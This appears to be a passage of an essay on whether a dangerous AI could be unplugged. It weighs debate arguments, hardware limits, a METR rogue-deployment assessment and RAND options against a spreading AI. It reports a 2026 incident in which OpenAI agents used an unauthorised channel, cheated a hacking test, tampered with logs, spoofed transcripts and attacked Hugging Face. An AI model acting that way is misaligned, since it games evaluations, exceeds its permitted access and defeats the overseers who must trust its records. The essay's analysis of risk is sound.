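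Narayanan thought that even this would be very hard to persuade people to accept. He expected companies to spend a trillion dollars or more on AI over the next two years, and said a pause would cause a depression because they would never earn the money back. Shapira replied that the money was already spent, and that today's AI could create trillions of dollars of value in uses people have already found. Neither man offered figures on whether existing models could repay the investment, which a government would want before deciding whether to press the button.

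The call with Alverin had ended before any of this, because the stream was almost out of time. Shapira told Alverin that Alverin was representing the everyman, who agrees that AI is scary but wonders whether we can just wait until it gets scarier. Shapira said he would love to have "better, snappier responses" to that, "besides yeah, maybe it could work".

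## The Manifest debate and the interviews: copies, speed and economic dependence

Alverin's plan kept the AI on one computer, where an off button could at least work. Elsewhere, Shapira has argued that a dangerous AI would run on many computers, that it would act faster than people can respond, and that people would find it too useful to turn off. Liam Robins, a maths student at George Washington University, already agreed that it would run on many computers, even though he thinks AI doom is very unlikely.

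Robins took part in the live debate at Manifest in June 2025. Soon afterwards, he wrote a blog post in which he worked through all eleven stops Shapira had used there and arrived at a P(Doom) of 2.76% by 2040. He gave only a 1% chance that AI won't be a physical threat. His objection to unplugging was that copies of an AI could be running on thousands or even millions of machines. People would have to recognise the danger and then coordinate to shut down every copy in time. If they missed one, it could persuade people to give it more computers or a robot body.

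Although Robins thought "just unplug it" was naive, he gave a version of it some chance of working two stops later, at "We have a safe AI development process". According to Metacast, the Manifest debate spent seventeen seconds on that stop. Robins took it to mean that people would identify an AI with bad goals and prevent it from taking over, and he gave that a 20% chance. He compared the AI companies to the Union army, which made many mistakes in the Civil War and won anyway.

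Most of his disagreement with Shapira comes from adjustments unrelated to unplugging an AI. The stops alone gave him a P(Doom) of about 31%. He then multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom were wrong, by 0.2 because a group of expert forecasters had put the risk at 0.12%, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials don't seem worried. (These multipliers should apply to the odds, which would give 3.8%.) The adjustment for the forecasters lowers the figure by far the most, and one reader pointed out that the forecasters' study had deliberately recruited people who were sceptical about AI risk.

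Part of Robins's reasoning about the 0.6 was that Sam Altman would pull the plug if he truly believed AI would kill him and his child, so his failure to do so suggests that he isn't very afraid. Shapira's story about the board that fires a cautious chief executive offers another explanation, which is that Altman could be frightened and still expect his rivals to carry on without him.

The two men went through the stops again in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, an episode from July 2025. They spent about half a minute on the physical threat. Robins said a superintelligence that wanted people dead would find a way, and Shapira agreed. Robins's P(doom) rose from 3% to 8% by the end, after a long argument about how much weight forecasters and insiders deserve. His agreement about unplugging therefore mainly suggests that an optimist doesn't need the objection. It is little evidence that an AI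 could copy itself, since neither man tried to show that it could.

### Where the copies would run

Shapira's most direct answer in that episode came at the stop about safe development. He thought Robins' 20% was "a little bit optimistic" but not crazy, because AI might develop slowly enough for people to get scared and stop it. He then argued against what he called the "off button intuition", which he associates with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's remark that he could just shoot the AI. Shapira compared AI to a computer virus, which has an off button only if somebody programmed one in, and said "those off buttons often have a way of breaking."

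Shapira told Destiny that he expects AIs to copy themselves because he predicts a contest among many AIs, in which the winners will be the ones that replicate and gather resources. This could start without an AI escaping, because somebody could run a program that is good at seizing resources. A customer might also ask Claude to write a new AI that makes more money, and Shapira doubts that Claude could pass its whole personality on to its successor.

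This reply works only if the AI can obtain and run on hardware that its owners don't control. A virus can do this easily because it is small and runs on ordinary computers. The largest AI models are much harder to host. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Shapira's own side. *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book, explains that training a modern AI takes many specialised chips working close together. As of 2025, only a few manufacturers made suitable chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sold some of the key technology for making them. The page uses this to argue that a treaty could work, but warns that the situation won't last.

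Running a finished model takes fewer chips than training it, so copies could spread further than that page might suggest. But an escaped AI would still have to rent or break into a data centre, and the owner could notice the missing computing power and switch off the machines.

METR assessed whether AIs could manage this in February and March 2026, using the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the assessment, gives the central finding that AI agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down. That is good evidence for the sceptic, at least about the models of early 2026. It also suggests that getting a copy running somewhere it shouldn't be, the first half of Shapira's premise, may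 be easier than keeping it there.

### If the copies had already spread

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation think tank, has examined what governments could do if an AI spread. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options" without considering whether they would work (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026). His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) looks at three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. He assumes that the AI is spreading around the world, poses an imminent catastrophic threat, and can survive without human maintenance workers.

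One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each blast would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the Earth's land would take roughly 150 blasts, with time between them for the atmosphere to recover. Buildings also weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts it to a tenth of its strength. The attack might therefore wreck the power grid but leave many computers working, possibly including the AI's backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

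The government could instead try to shut down the internet. The most practical target might be the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But many other servers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would continue for about a day. An AI could also save the numerical addresses, and then it wouldn't need the system.

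Cutting the physical connections would be harder still. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Attacking the busiest 10 or 20 exchange points and some important cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would carry some of the rest. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

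The remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer" programs would try to remove the AI from infected machines. Nobody has shown that either would work against a sophisticated AI, and Vermeer warns that people could lose control of these programs too.

He concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is most important. This supports Shapira's point that once an AI has copied itself around the world, there may be no way to shut it down without doing enormous damage.

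But Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, which is what most people mean by unplugging. He says these would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if authorities could identify specific targets. He assumes the AI has already copied itself and considers what happens next, so a sceptic who thinks it would still be in a few known buildings can accept everything he says.

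Vermeer also points out that nobody can know how well the pulse would work without setting one off. Donal O'Doherty, who interviewed Shapira for the *Collective Wisdom Podcast* in 2025, had raised the general problem of reasoning about things people can't test. Shapira gave the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which had to unfold correctly in space on the first try, and did. The telescope shows what careful planning can achieve, but its engineers had a finished plan before launch and no opponent working against them.

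### A superintelligence on a laptop

Destiny thought governments could find any large data centre, and Shapira agreed that this was a choke point. If all the dangerous AIs were in known buildings and four or five company leaders could turn them off, he said, "Maybe they'll be smart enough to pull the plug." He doesn't count on it, partly because he thinks a 2026 MacBook has enough computing power to run a superintelligence.

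His argument starts from the human brain, which he described to O'Doherty as a "two-pound piece of meat". It uses about twenty watts, much of which goes on keeping its own cells alive, and it sends signals with slow chemicals. Yet twenty watts were enough to power Einstein's brain. A machine that didn't have to digest food or fight off infections should be able to do better with the same power.

This makes it plausible that a very intelligent machine could be small. It doesn't show that a MacBook's chips could do what a brain does, or that anyone is close to writing the software. The two-gigawatt data centre that Shapira mentioned to Destiny would use as much power as 100 million brains. Some of that power would go on serving many users at once, but the comparison still suggests that engineers may be far from matching the brain's efficiency. Shapira expects researchers to close the gap with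 some "extra secret sauce", a design more like the brain than today's language models are. He told Destiny that the laptop version would be only a few years behind the data centres, but didn't explain how he arrived at that estimate.

Until somebody finds the secret sauce, the laptop argument gives no reason to think that unplugging a data centre would fail. Someone who says "just unplug it" could be right for several years and then wrong. The argument is also a problem for Shapira's own policy, since an off button in every data centre won't stop an AI on a student's desk. When Destiny asked him about this, he conceded, "My ideal scenario, we're still screwed," though he thinks people are "even more screwed" without a pause or an off button.

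### Tireless minds and slow people

When Destiny said that he hadn't yet seen an AI do anything alarming, Shapira asked him to imagine a data centre holding millions of "always-on brains" that are more capable than all human brains and that keep planning and carrying out series of steps. He said people feel safe today because they can "reach around the back of the AI and turn it off." Eventually, he said, people will press the button and nothing will happen, because the AI will have already worked out how to turn *them* off.

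This is one of his thinner replies, because he doesn't say what the AI would have done to the button or how long it would have needed. His argument requires the AI to act faster than people can notice the danger and decide what to do. *Un-unpluggability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out this premise more carefully. If something becomes powerful quickly enough, people can't react in time even if they have access to the switch. But the AI doesn't have to be especially fast if people are slow. For example, it could take three weeks to protect itself and still succeed if a government needed three months to agree that there was a problem.

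In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents provided a partial test. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and were supposed to work in isolation from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel. Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

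About 700 of them also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from Argentina's defence university, gives the total as more than 70,000 messages and files. Over seven days, that is about seven a minute, so a person assigned to read every message would have fallen behind almost immediately.

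*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. That is a serious problem for any plan that relies on noticing danger, because an official deciding whether to shut down an AI would want to check its records first.

The incident makes Shapira's worry about speed more believable. The company owned the agents and was running the test, but it still faced a multi-day hacking campaign and then a compromise of its own infrastructure. In February, Destiny had said that a serious hack by an AI would raise his P(Doom) by twenty or thirty points, and this looks like the kind of hack he meant.

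But according to noze, the investigators concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the scoring system worked. The agents weren't trying to take over the world, and an AI with their goal may have little reason to prepare for a shutdown. The attack is therefore much better evidence about whether people would notice a problem than about whether they could turn the AI off. Humans were still running OpenAI afterwards, and two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent a total of six days investigating on its premises.

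### Phones in schools

Even if people noticed the danger in time and could reach every machine, they might decide that they depended on the AI too much to turn it off. Destiny made this argument more clearly than Shapira did. He imagined a world ten years in the future in which every programmer relies heavily on AI, many other people use it for many purposes, and somebody announces that it must be shut down. He compared this to the trouble people already have banning phones and social media, even for children at school.

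Shapira didn't pursue the comparison and went straight on to the tireless minds. Earlier in the conversation he had said that AIs were "making so much money for people", which was one reason he doubted anyone could get the data centres shut down. He gave this point about economic dependence only a sentence and spent more time on how much people like their chatbots.

Phones in schools are a rather mild case. Parents and teachers disagree about how much harm the phones do, and distracted students aren't an emergency. Officials would presumably accept much more disruption to stop an AI that was killing people. The comparison is more convincing for the period before any such deaths, when some experts are alarmed, the evidence is disputed and millions of businesses would lose money if the AI were shut down.

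The Fable ban is a better guide to what officials will tolerate. They kept a popular model from its customers for nineteen days, so they didn't think the public's attachment to it made that impossible. But most customers could switch to a competitor's model or an older one of Anthropic's. If the government turned off all the capable models at once, customers would have no capable model to switch to.

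Vermeer expects an unprepared shutdown of the internet to cause massive economic harm, because industrial control systems, banks, traffic control and emergency services all depend on it. The more these services come to depend on AI as well, the closer the cost of unplugging AI will get to the cost of unplugging the internet. Governments could reduce that cost by requiring essential services to keep a way of working without AI. They would have to do this in advance, and hospitals and banks would have to keep paying for backups they might never use.
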